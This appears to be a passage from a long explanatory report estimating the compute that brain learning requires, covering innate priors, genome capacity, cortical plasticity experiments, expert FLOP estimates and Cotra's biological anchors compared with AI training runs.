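Our distant ancestors didn't play chess or weld, so the first premise is hard to dispute as it stands. But a new task can rely mostly on old abilities. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that reading reuses parts of the visual cortex that already recognised objects. A child who learns to read can already see shapes and understand speech, and mainly has to learn how written shapes correspond to speech.

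Reusing existing skills makes weak learning methods more plausible. Suppose learning to juggle requires changes in only 10,000 of the juggler's neurons, because her existing skills cover the rest. Node perturbation then needs about 10,000 trials for each estimate of the slope. At one throw per second, that takes just under three hours, so her thirty hours of practice would give her about ten estimates. If juggling required changes in a billion neurons, a single estimate would take more than thirty years. Oripov and colleagues found that networks can learn from much poorer estimates than these, so perturbation might be enough for a skill that relies heavily on existing ones.

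The juggler's old abilities also need explaining. If she learned as a child to follow a moving object and catch it, her learning method had to work then, with far less to build on. She had less to learn if evolution supplied those abilities.

In many cases evolution seems to supply a framework and experience fills it in. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, gives the example of place cells. A map of space appears in the hippocampus when young rats first explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form place cells is innate. But the rats have to learn which cell goes with which place, and they form new place fields in every new environment. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces the first time they see them, but they have to learn to recognise individuals.

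Generality also has a mathematical limit. Zador cites the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learning method does badly on some kinds of data, so no brain can be a completely general learner. This doesn't refute Richards, whose argument only requires that people can learn a wide range of tasks.

A more serious problem for the first premise is that the tasks people invent are not a random sample of possible tasks. Games, tools and alphabets survive only if people can learn them. Almost nobody learns to read barcodes by eye, although a cheap scanner reads them easily. The number of new things people have mastered therefore makes human learning look more general than it is.

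### Where the saving in data comes from

Zador compares children with an artificial network that learned to answer questions about pictures. The network trained on more than 1e7 labelled examples, each pairing a question with its answer. A child who asked one question every second for twelve hours a day would need nearly eight months to hear that many answers.

Since no child does this, children can't learn mainly from labelled examples. Backpropagation may still be powerful enough to explain how they learn, because it can also use data without labels. For example, a network can predict what it will see next and treat the difference between the prediction and the actual image as its error. A child who made ten such predictions per second would get 1e8 examples in 1e7 seconds, without anyone having to label them.

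This extra data would help backpropagation much more than perturbation. Ten predictions per second for thirty years come to about 1e10 trials, a tenth of the number node perturbation needs to estimate one slope for all 1e11 neurons at once. So the second premise still holds if experience includes everything a person sees and hears, at least for learning that involves a large part of the brain.

Zador's own explanation is that animals rely on innate priors more than on clever learning algorithms. A prior saves data by ruling out possibilities in advance. He illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A learner that considers only straight lines needs two points to find the right one, and predicts that the next number is 10. A learner that considers all fourth-degree polynomials has to set five coefficients, so four points are not enough. It could predict 42, because the formula

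2x + (4/3) × (x − 1) × (x − 2) × (x − 3) × (x − 4)

matches all four numbers and gives 42 for the fifth.

Both learners could use the same update rule. The one limited to straight lines needs less data because it has fewer possibilities to choose between, and less arithmetic per example because it adjusts two numbers instead of five. So fast learning alone doesn't show that the brain has a powerful update rule, and Richards's third step doesn't follow from the first two unless something rules out a strong prior.

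Animals provide plenty of evidence for strong priors. A colt can walk within hours of birth, after only about 1e4 seconds of life, and spiders are born ready to hunt. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the example of newly hatched turtles, which head for the sea. These animals have little or no time to learn such behaviors by any method.

Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. In an experiment, pups raised by mothers of another species still dug like their biological parents, which indicates that the difference comes from inheritance rather than upbringing.

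These examples concern tasks that the animals' ancestors faced repeatedly, so they don't explain how people learn chess. Zador calls humans an outlier that may spend more time learning than any other animal. He argues that if two species reach the same adult performance, one that starts at 98% of it will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up. Learning is worth the delay if it leads to better adult performance, or if the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are. The long human childhood suggests that learning brought our ancestors unusually large benefits.

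Comparing a machine with a child is more informative when both have the same experience. If a network that starts with random weights learns a skill as well as the child does from the same sights and sounds, the skill requires neither a special prior nor a stronger update rule than the network's. If the network learns less, the child might have a better prior, a better update rule or both, so the result can't show that the brain needs more compute per second.

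### An experiment with artificial genomes

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much an inherited prior can help an artificial network. A small network serves as a "genome" for a larger one. It takes code numbers for two of the larger network's neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The small network has far fewer parameters than the larger one has weights, so it can't memorise all the weights and has to find patterns in them.

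The team trained the large network briefly on a task, then trained the small one, the genome, to reproduce the resulting weights. They restarted the large network from this imperfect copy and repeated the process, 500 times for handwritten digits. The large network for digits had 636,010 parameters and reached about 98% accuracy with ordinary training. A genome 322 times smaller produced a network that scored 94% before any training of its own. With a genome 1,038 times smaller, it scored 79%.

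On colour photographs of ten kinds of objects, a network whose starting weights came from a genome 92 times smaller than the network scored 76% before training, compared with 10% for random weights and 89% after full training. The team was surprised that it then improved no faster than an ordinary network would from the same level. The inherited weights replaced the early part of training but did not help the network learn more from later examples.

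If brains worked the same way, innate structure would explain why animals are competent at birth but not why people learn new skills quickly. But the experiments on new tasks gave mixed results. A network that inherited weights for recognising digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started with random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. A network that inherited weights trained on the colour photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of 20. The compressed genome helped as much as a full copy of the weights.

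The layers closest to the input accounted for much of this benefit, while inheriting only the last two layers slowed learning. The early layers presumably detected features useful in many kinds of pictures. A prior can therefore be general too. Evolution might have prepared people for chess, even though none of their ancestors played it, by providing features and habits of attention useful for many tasks.

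The experiment differs from evolution in important ways. The small network learned directly from weights the large one had acquired during its "lifetime", whereas animals don't genetically inherit what their parents learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Their highest successful compression, about 3,500-fold in a video game, is also far less than a human genome would need.

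The networks with inherited weights and those with random weights both learned by gradient descent, which is the most useful detail for the compute estimate. At the same size, they needed the same arithmetic for each example. The prior reduced the number of examples needed without changing the learning overhead.

### How much a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3e9 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds, so each can store 2 bits, and the whole genome can store at most 6e9 bits, or 0.75 gigabytes.

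Zador compares this with the information needed to list every connection in the brain. Picking one target out of 1e11 neurons takes log₂(1e11), or about 37 bits. For 1e14 synapses, the list would take

1e14 × 37 = 3.7e15 bits

or about 460 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even if the genome contained nothing else. Recording each synapse's strength at 5 bits would add another 5e14 bits.

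The genome is too small to list every connection only when the brain is large. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that a table of every possible connection between the 302 neurons of *C. elegans* has about 9e4 entries, while the worm's genome can hold about 2e8 bits. The worm's genome could therefore specify its wiring connection by connection, but the human genome has to encode rules for wiring the brain.

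Experience need not supply the remaining 3.7e15 bits. A one-line rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can specify the wiring of a network of any size, and other connections may be partly random. The calculation shows that the genome can't list the connections, but not how many of them depend on learning.

A reward that is either good or bad carries at most one bit. At one reward per second, a person receives at most 1e9 bits in thirty years, about a sixth of what the genome can hold. If the adult brain contains much more useful detail than the genome's rules can generate, most of that detail has to come from the senses rather than from rewards. Filling the whole list from experience would take 3.7 million useful bits per second for thirty years, which suggests that much of the wiring must follow from rules or chance.

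The genome also has to encode the update rule, but we can infer almost nothing from the genome's size about how much compute the rule needs. A programmer can write backpropagation in a few lines. Real-time recurrent learning is also short to write down, but it would need 2e31 FLOP/s for the reference brain.

The size of the human genome is not a fixed physical limit either, since the marbled lungfish's genome is, according to Zador, more than 40 times as large. He suggests that a small genome may even be an advantage, because it forces evolution to keep general wiring rules instead of solutions to particular problems. This is speculative, but it fits the house-number experiment, in which the compressed early layers sometimes transferred better than the originals. A network that inherited only the compressed first layer reached 50% accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with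 4.8 for one that inherited an uncompressed copy.

### A uniform cortex or many specialists

Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's specialisation is present before learning starts. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that all parts of the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, share a basic circuit and perform the same basic operation. On this view, one region handles vision and another language largely because they receive different inputs.

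Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, builds on this idea. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes how he divides the brain into a steering subsystem and a learning subsystem, which consists mainly of the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. In his view, the learning subsystem produces little of use at birth and acquires its abilities through continuous learning. Evolution could still supply a great deal of innate structure, including the learning method, the large-scale wiring between regions, and the steering subsystem's drives and reflexes.

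In *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, O'Reilly (2026) holds that any sufficient account of the neocortex must approximate a powerful, general-purpose learning algorithm known to scale to human-level intelligence. This requirement may be a sensible way to choose between theories, but it isn't independent support for Richards, because it assumes what Richards is trying to establish.

Other researchers think more of the ability is present from the start. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants have core knowledge, a few early systems for representing things such as objects, other people's actions and number. C. R. Gallistel, who studies animal learning, argues that brains contain many learning mechanisms, each adapted to one kind of problem. For example, a foraging ant can keep track of its position relative to the nest by adding up its own movements. A network could do this by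 changing its activity while its weights stay fixed, so this kind of learning might not require an update rule.

Zador thinks most animal behaviour is innate, but he also notes that the wiring of the visual cortex is quite similar to that of the auditory cortex, and suggests that a common circuit, with minor variations, may serve many tasks.

The same brain regions perform the same functions in nearly everyone. Innate specialization could explain this pattern, but so could a uniform cortex whose inputs always arrive in the same places. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have to send a region input it doesn't normally receive.

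### What happens when the inputs change

Researchers operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays sound to the auditory cortex. *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (Sharma, Angelucci and Sur, 2000) reports that the auditory cortex of these animals developed clusters of neurons that respond most strongly to edges tilted at the same angle, a characteristic feature of the visual cortex.

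Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000), in *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, tested whether ferrets could see with this rewired cortex. They rewired only one side of the brain. According to Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006), they trained the ferrets to go left when a light was presented to the normal side and right when they heard a sound. They then presented a light to the rewired side. The ferrets went left, whereas they would have gone right if they had perceived the light as a sound.

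The researchers also removed the usual visual route on the rewired side, and the ferrets still responded to light. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, responses to light fell sharply but responses to sound did not. The ferrets had therefore been using the rewired auditory cortex to detect light.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, accept these results but dispute the usual interpretation. They argue that a region has reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it doesn't perform in normal animals, and the animal uses that computation in its behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex had a new input and a new map of edge orientations. But the behavioural task only required the ferrets to detect a light, which they could have done without the map.

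Makin and Krakauer think the auditory cortex applied a generic ability, detecting a signal, to an unusual input. More broadly, they argue that no part of the cortex, at any age, can take on an arbitrary new function, and that apparent takeovers come from strengthening connections and abilities that already exist. One of their examples is a study of mice in which a stroke destroyed the patch of cortex for a single whisker. Neighbouring neurons that already responded to that whisker could come to respond more strongly, but only after the researchers plucked all the other whiskers. The number of neurons responding to it did not rise above normal.

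Makin and Krakauer's criticism weakens the claim that any region can learn anything, but it is less of a problem for the idea of a uniform cortex. Von Melchner and colleagues had suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations whatever the sense, which is close to Mountcastle's proposal. Makin and Krakauer quote this suggestion in support of their own view. The same experiment can therefore be evidence against flexible regions and for a shared circuit.

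The ferret experiment is also poor evidence for backpropagation. Shuvaev and colleagues note that structures such as the visual cortex's orientation columns can organise themselves through simple rules that depend on use. A local rule might therefore have been enough to form the ferrets' new map, even if they had used it to distinguish edges.

In *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999) found that sending visual signals into the auditory pathway altered the connections between the two halves of the cortex, but not the projections from the thalamus to the cortex. Experience seems to set some connections while development fixes others.

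Blindness is a natural version of the experiment in people. The review *Crossmodal plasticity and hearing capabilities following blindness* describes regions of the visual cortex that respond to sound in blind people. Blind people whose visual cortex responds more strongly to sound also locate sounds more accurately, though this correlation alone can't establish that the activity causes the better hearing.

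Visual regions that process sound in blind people often do the same kind of processing as in sighted people. Some that blind people use to locate sounds also help sighted people judge where objects are. In one study, researchers could tell which way blind people thought a sound was moving from activity in an area that normally processes visual motion, but they could not do this with sighted people. The results suggest that a region can apply its existing computation to a new sense, which is a much smaller change than learning an unrelated task from scratch.

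*Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex* (Meredith and Allman, 2012) reports a more dramatic change. The researchers damaged the hearing of three young ferrets and recorded from 132 neurons in the auditory cortex once the animals had matured. Touch activated 72% of these neurons, compared with 1% in ferrets with normal hearing. An earlier study found that touch also took over this region in ferrets deafened as adults. But three animals are a small sample, and a neuron that responds to touch doesn't necessarily help the animal feel. Makin and Krakauer would attribute the change to weak inputs that existed before the hearing loss.

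These experiments show which inputs a region can handle. None of them compared how much experience the region needed with how much a particular learning method would need, so they don't test Richards's second premise.

### From generality to FLOP

The generality of human learning can affect compute through the brain's learning method, the share of synapses that can change, and the number of steps learning takes. Only the first two affect the compute per second.

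If innate wiring fixes nine in ten of the reference brain's synapses and only the rest can learn, a local rule needs a tenth as much arithmetic. Backpropagation saves less, because it may have to pass errors through the fixed synapses to reach the ones that can change. In that case it saves only on calculating the slopes, so the total falls from the equivalent of 3 forward passes to 2.1.

| Method | FLOP/s if every synapse can change | FLOP/s if one in ten can change |
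|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, at each spike | 2.4e15 | 1.5e15 |
| Three-factor, at each spike | 7.6e15 | 2.0e15 |
| Backpropagation, three passes | 4.2e15 | 2.9e15 |
| Backpropagation with ten curvature products | 4.6e16 | 3.2e16 |

These totals include the snapshot and assume that errors are as sparse as spikes. Holding 90% of the synapses fixed lowers the total less than fourfold for every method, while the choice of method changes it about 20-fold. The one-in-ten share is only an illustration, since none of the evidence above gives a reliable figure.

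A narrow learner therefore doesn't necessarily need less compute per second than a general one, because the learning overhead depends on what happens at each synapse, not on how many tasks the animal can learn. An animal that could learn only to recognise faces, but did so by backpropagation through all its synapses, would have an overhead of 3. An animal that learned hundreds of different tasks with a Hebbian rule would have an overhead of only 1.7, if such a weak rule could manage them.

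A prior mainly affects the number of steps. At 4.2e15 FLOP/s, the juggler's thirty hours of practice take about 4.5e20 FLOP. If a learner without her earlier skills needed 100 times as much practice, it would use 4.5e22 FLOP at the same rate. The difference matters mainly when training a system from scratch rather than starting from a scan of an adult brain.

The number of steps is fixed even in an emulation of a particular person, however good her priors are. A better prior could shorten training or allow a weaker learning method if the system only has to reach the human level. But the builders would have to supply that prior themselves, and nobody yet knows how to read it from the genome.

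The case for a method that uses more compute than backpropagation therefore depends on showing that people learn from less experience than backpropagation needs, even when the network has an equally good prior and the same sensory input. This is hard to test fairly. Comparing a child with a network trained on 1e7 labelled pictures meets neither condition.

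## Estimates per second and over a lifetime

Nobody has settled which learning method the brain uses, but several researchers have estimated how much compute learning adds. Carlsmith gathered most of their figures in 2019 and 2020. David Dalrymple (known online as davidad), one of the experts Carlsmith consulted, defended a much higher figure in a later online exchange. Some researchers gave their estimates in FLOP per spike through a synapse, and others gave a multiple of the compute for a static brain. The table converts each figure to FLOP/s for the reference brain.

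| Who | Budget for learning | FLOP/s added to the reference brain | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 1 to 100 FLOP per spike | 1e14 to 1e16 | Known learning rules, slow chemistry, energy use and other experts' views |
| Marblestone | Within one or two orders of magnitude of 1 FLOP per spike | Up to 1e16 | Compute for three-factor rules and methods like backpropagation |
| Richards | About ten times a baseline of 1 FLOP per spike | 1e15 | Best guess, favouring a method that scales like backpropagation |
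| Sarpeshkar | At least 10 FLOP per spike | At least 1e15 | Assumption in his count of a synapse's operations |
| Pearlmutter | As much as a baseline of 100 FLOP per spike | 1e16 | Overhead of algorithms known to work in large systems |
| Dalrymple | About 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second, mostly for learning | About 1e17 | Fast, interacting chemistry inside neurons |
| Kording | As much as processing, which he puts at up to 1e20 FLOP/s | Up to 1e20 | Changes in ion channels as well as synapses |

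Carlsmith thinks learning might add almost nothing to the compute needed, because much of its chemistry is slower than signalling. He estimates that 1 to 10 FLOP per spike would cover Hebbian rules and short-term plasticity, and that 100 would cover a chain of hidden variables with some room to spare. He also allows 1 to 100 FLOP for a spike's immediate effect on the receiving neuron. Adding the same amount for learning raises the top of his range from 2e17 to 3e17 FLOP/s, with the neurons' firing included in both figures. Since he rounds to powers of ten, his overall range stays at 1e13 to 1e17.

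Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to match human performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s at under 10%, partly because of a physical limit. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit. At body temperature, a brain running on 20 watts could erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, this also limits the brain's total operations per second, including those used for learning and signalling. Carlsmith finds arguments of this kind persuasive but not conclusive.

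Dalrymple's figure is within that limit but at the top of Carlsmith's range. He treats each compartment of a neuron as a system of about ten variables that changes about 100 times per second, which gives 1,000 variable updates per second. He argues that the neuron's chemistry matters because it changes the neuron for later, though people often dismiss it as too slow to affect what a neuron does with a spike. He says his estimate would be a lot lower for a brain that didn't learn.

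His count allows only one FLOP per variable at each update, which is very little if the variables interact in complicated ways. If each of the ten variables depended on all ten, at 2 FLOP per interaction, a synapse would need 20,000 FLOP per second and the reference brain would need 2e18. His count could also be too high, because nobody has shown that learning depends on all ten variables. At one spike per second, his estimate of 1,000 FLOP per synapse per second equals 1,000 FLOP per spike, close to the level that Marblestone would find very strange.

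The table's seven entries are not independent measurements, so averaging them would be a mistake. Several of the experts reasoned from the same few algorithms, and Carlsmith warns that his way of finding interviewees probably favoured people sympathetic to low figures. He also reports that one interviewee, Eric Jonas, was unconvinced by every argument he had heard for a limit on how much state a neuron can store.

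The experts acknowledged their uncertainty to Open Philanthropy. According to its notes, Richards said the right budget could be higher or lower than his. Marblestone said there was a substantial probability that his own estimates rested on some basic confusion. Pearlmutter answered "the truth is: we don't know" when asked how much detail a brain model needs.

### The same learning on different baselines

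Richards and Sarpeshkar both allow about 10 FLOP per spike for learning, but they add it to different baselines. Richards's baseline is 1 FLOP per spike, so learning multiplies the compute needed by 11. Sarpeshkar's is 41 FLOP, 40 of them for the way a spike's effect rises and fades, so learning multiplies the compute by only about 1.2. Pearlmutter estimates that learning doubles the compute, but his baseline is 100 FLOP per spike, so he allows ten times as much for learning as Richards does.

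The next table shows the budget both ways. The third column assumes that learning adds 1e15 FLOP/s regardless of the baseline, and the last assumes that it doubles the baseline.

| Static baseline | FLOP/s | Overhead if learning adds 1e15 FLOP/s | FLOP/s added by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses alone, 1 FLOP per spike | 1e14 | 11 | 1e14 |
| The same synapses with Izhikevich neurons | 1.4e15 | 1.7 | 1.4e15 |
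| Synapses alone, 41 FLOP per spike | 4.1e15 | 1.2 | 4.1e15 |
| Synapses alone, 100 FLOP per spike | 1e16 | 1.1 | 1e16 |
| Synapses at 1 FLOP per spike with Hodgkin-Huxley neurons | 1.2e17 | 1.01 | 1.2e17 |

A multiplier calculated from one baseline can be badly inaccurate for another. Applying Richards's factor of 11 to the snapshot with Izhikevich neurons would give 1.5e16 FLOP/s, more than six times the 2.4e15 that his budget implies.

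The learning method determines whether to carry over the amount or the ratio. A local rule does the same arithmetic at a synapse however complicated the neuron model is, so the amount carries over. Backpropagation works backwards through everything computed in the forward pass, including the neuron's own equations. If the neuron model needs ten times as much compute, so does the backward pass through it, and the ratio is the better guide. The experts' disagreement about overhead therefore partly reflects different baselines and partly different ideas of what learning involves.

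### From a rate to a total

Thirty years is about 1e9 seconds, so learning at 1e15 FLOP/s for that long takes 1e24 FLOP. Carlsmith's full range gives 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. Running the reference brain's snapshot for the same period takes 1.4e24 FLOP, and Richards's budget raises that to 2.4e24. Pearlmutter's baseline and factor of two give a total of 2e25. Dalrymple's rate gives 1e26 over thirty years, but his own calculation used 3e8 seconds, about ten years, which gives 3e25.

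The length of the lifetime affects the total much less than the rate does. Steven Byrnes thinks thirty years is more than an AI system would need, because the cleverest fifteen-year-olds can program better than most adults. Using fifteen years would halve the total, whereas the high end of Carlsmith's range for the rate is 10,000 times the low end.

A computer could do thirty years of human learning in much less time. AlphaStar, a system that DeepMind trained to play the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 1e23 FLOP in 14 days. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021), Byrnes calculates that hardware running at the same speed would complete 1e24 FLOP in 140 days, about 80 times faster than a person going through those thirty years. This requires learning that can be split among as many processors as AlphaStar's was, and experience that can be sped up. A simulated juggler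 could practise at 80 times normal speed, but a robot juggling real balls could not, because gravity limits how fast they fall.

### Cotra's lifetime anchor

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used his estimates in a 2020 draft report on when developers could afford to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. The brain shows that some amount of compute is enough to produce general intelligence, but it is unclear which compute to count. Cotra therefore used six possible answers, which she called biological anchors, and gave each a weight. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, summarized her central figures in *Grokking bioanchors* (2022).

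The lifetime anchor assumes that training transformative AI takes about as much compute as a brain uses while growing up. Cotra reached her figure in three steps:

1. She multiplied 1e15 FLOP/s by thirty years to get 1e24 FLOP.
2. She multiplied this by about 1,000, to allow for machines being less efficient than brains, and got 1e27.
3. She lowered the probability of the smallest values, which moved the median to about 1e28.

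One reason for the factor of 1,000 was that many AI systems already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. Another was Christiano's brief comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to make and use 10 to 1,000 times more energy to run. Cotra thought lifetime compute was more like the cost of making something than the cost of running it.

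She made the third adjustment because 1e24 FLOP would have cost only about $10 million in 2019. Many companies could have afforded that, or even a hundred times as much, and none of them had produced transformative AI. She also doubted that a system could learn such broad abilities from feedback that arrived within seconds, because many important tasks take much longer to show whether a change in behaviour has helped. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5%.

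Cotra gave 75% of the weight to four anchors that combine the brain's processing rate with estimates of how much training data a machine would need. Their medians run from about 1e32 to 1e37 FLOP. At 1e15 FLOP per second of experience, even 1e32 FLOP would cover about three billion years. She assigned the final 10% to the possibility that all six anchors were much too low.

### What Byrnes objects to

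Byrnes argues that the lifetime anchor deserves more weight if human intelligence depends on a learning algorithm that is fundamentally different from today's deep networks, that people could understand, and that nobody has found yet. He says he doesn't exactly believe all of this, so his argument shows what would follow from these assumptions and isn't a forecast.

If the assumptions are right, rich companies' failure to build transformative AI in 2019 is no evidence about how much compute it requires, because they couldn't use an algorithm that nobody knew. The large amount of data that deep networks need is also irrelevant, because a machine that learned by the brain's method should need about as much experience as a brain.

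Byrnes also accuses Cotra of counting the inefficiency of machines twice. A computer that performs 5e9 FLOP per joule would need 200 kilowatts to provide 1e15 FLOP/s, which already makes it 10,000 times less efficient than a brain running on about 20 watts. Multiplying by another 1,000 because things people make are generally worse than things found in nature would give 200 megawatts. This extra step makes no sense, since Carlsmith's estimate already converts the brain's activity into a computer's arithmetic.

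This is a good argument about hardware, but it doesn't justify dropping the whole factor. Carlsmith's estimate is a rate, so it doesn't include how many seconds of experience a machine needs. If a machine needed 1,000 lifetimes of experience to learn what a person learns in one, its total compute would be 1,000 times as high, without any double counting. Byrnes avoids this problem only by assuming that the machine learns as efficiently as a brain.

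His own guess is that the factor should be well below 1, because engineers who understood what a group of neurons was for could write a program that did the same job directly. For example, some circuits of about 30 neurons produce a repeating wave of activity. Simulating them with Izhikevich models takes 390,000 FLOP/s. A program that instead calculated sin(ωt + φ) every millisecond would take about 12,000 FLOP/s, less than a thirtieth as much, if a sine counts as ten operations. Pearlmutter similarly told Open Philanthropy that computers can use tricks that brains can't, and that brains may devote part of their capacity to maintenance that computers don't need.

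Nobody knows how far such savings extend, and they are easiest to find in circuits whose purpose is already clear. They also help much less when emulating a particular individual. A sine wave can replace the 30 neurons only while they produce a sine wave. If experience can change the circuit's rhythm or make one neuron drop out of it, the program has to reproduce those changes too.

### Counting the compute of evolution

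Cotra's evolution anchor starts much earlier, with the first neurons, and treats natural selection as a search that found the human brain. She assumed that about 1e21 animals with neurons were alive at any time, and that the average one computed about as much per second as a nematode worm such as *C. elegans*. Her median estimate was 1e41 FLOP, and she gave this anchor a weight of 10%.

The evolution anchor depends on the choice of baseline, as the learning overhead does, and the choice of neuron model alone can move it by nearly five orders of magnitude. Neurons appeared somewhat more than half a billion years ago, or about 2e16 seconds, so a total of 1e41 FLOP implies roughly 5,000 FLOP/s per animal. An Izhikevich model for each of the worm's 302 neurons would need about 4e6 FLOP/s and raise the total to 8e43 FLOP. Hodgkin-Huxley models would raise it to about 7e45 FLOP.

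The anchor also counts only the computation inside nervous systems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* argues that a computer repeating evolution would have to simulate the animals' surroundings as well. Supplying text takes almost no compute and a simple video game takes little, but a world with food, weather and predators could take a great deal. But the anchor might instead be much too high, since engineers may be able to search far more efficiently than random mutation does.

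The post *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* argues that only evolution's total compute matters, because a single brain's lifetime leaves out nearly all the compute that went into producing it. This makes sense for anyone who has to discover a learning method from nothing, but less so for someone copying a brain. If a laboratory could read both *w* and *U* from living tissue, it would have the results of evolution's search without repeating it. If it could read only *w*, it would still have to search for *U*, but it would start with an example of what *U* had produced.

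### Comparison with AI training runs

Training AlphaStar in 2019 took 1e23 FLOP, a tenth of the lifetime total at 1e15 FLOP/s. Training PaLM, a language model that Google introduced in 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP, or two and a half times the lifetime total.

Developers have trained larger models since then. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, reports that she found the compute available for AI had grown at a steady rate for years. The last row of the table shows where a run with 100 times PaLM's compute would fall.

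| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes at 1e13 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 1e15 FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 1e17 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 1e23 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| PaLM | 2.5e24 | 250 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| Illustration: 100 times PaLM | 2.5e26 | 25,000 | 250 | 2.5 |

Across Carlsmith's range, training PaLM used between 1/40 and 250 times the compute of a human lifetime, so we can't tell from this comparison whether it used more than a person does.

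Suppose a machine matched a person's abilities in every respect after using 100 times the 1e24 FLOP estimated for a human lifetime. The brain might have a better learning method, one that gets 100 times as much out of each second of experience. Or evolution might have supplied the prior, so that a child inherits most of what the machine has to use its extra compute to learn. The brain estimate may also be too low. At Dalrymple's rate, a thirty-year lifetime takes 1e26 FLOP, the same as the machine's total.

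The explanations can also be combined:

apparent gap = advantage of method × advantage of prior × error in brain figure

The comparison gives only the product of three unknown factors, so it can't determine the size of each one. A gap of 100 could be 100 × 1 × 1, 1 × 100 × 1, 1 × 1 × 100 or 5 × 5 × 4. Measuring the machine's compute more accurately would improve the estimate of the gap, but it wouldn't show how to divide the gap among the factors.

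The comparison is even weaker for actual systems, because none of them learned the same things as a person. AlphaStar mastered one game, and PaLM learned from more text than anyone could read, but neither learned to catch a ball. A system trained with less than one lifetime's compute might have needed less because it learned less.

These explanations have different consequences for an emulation. If the brain's advantage comes from an inherited prior, a good scan of an adult brain already contains much of that prior. If it comes from the brain's learning method, the emulation needs the right update rule before it can learn as the original did. If the brain figure is too low by a factor of 100, the emulation may need 100 times the estimated compute from the first second it runs.
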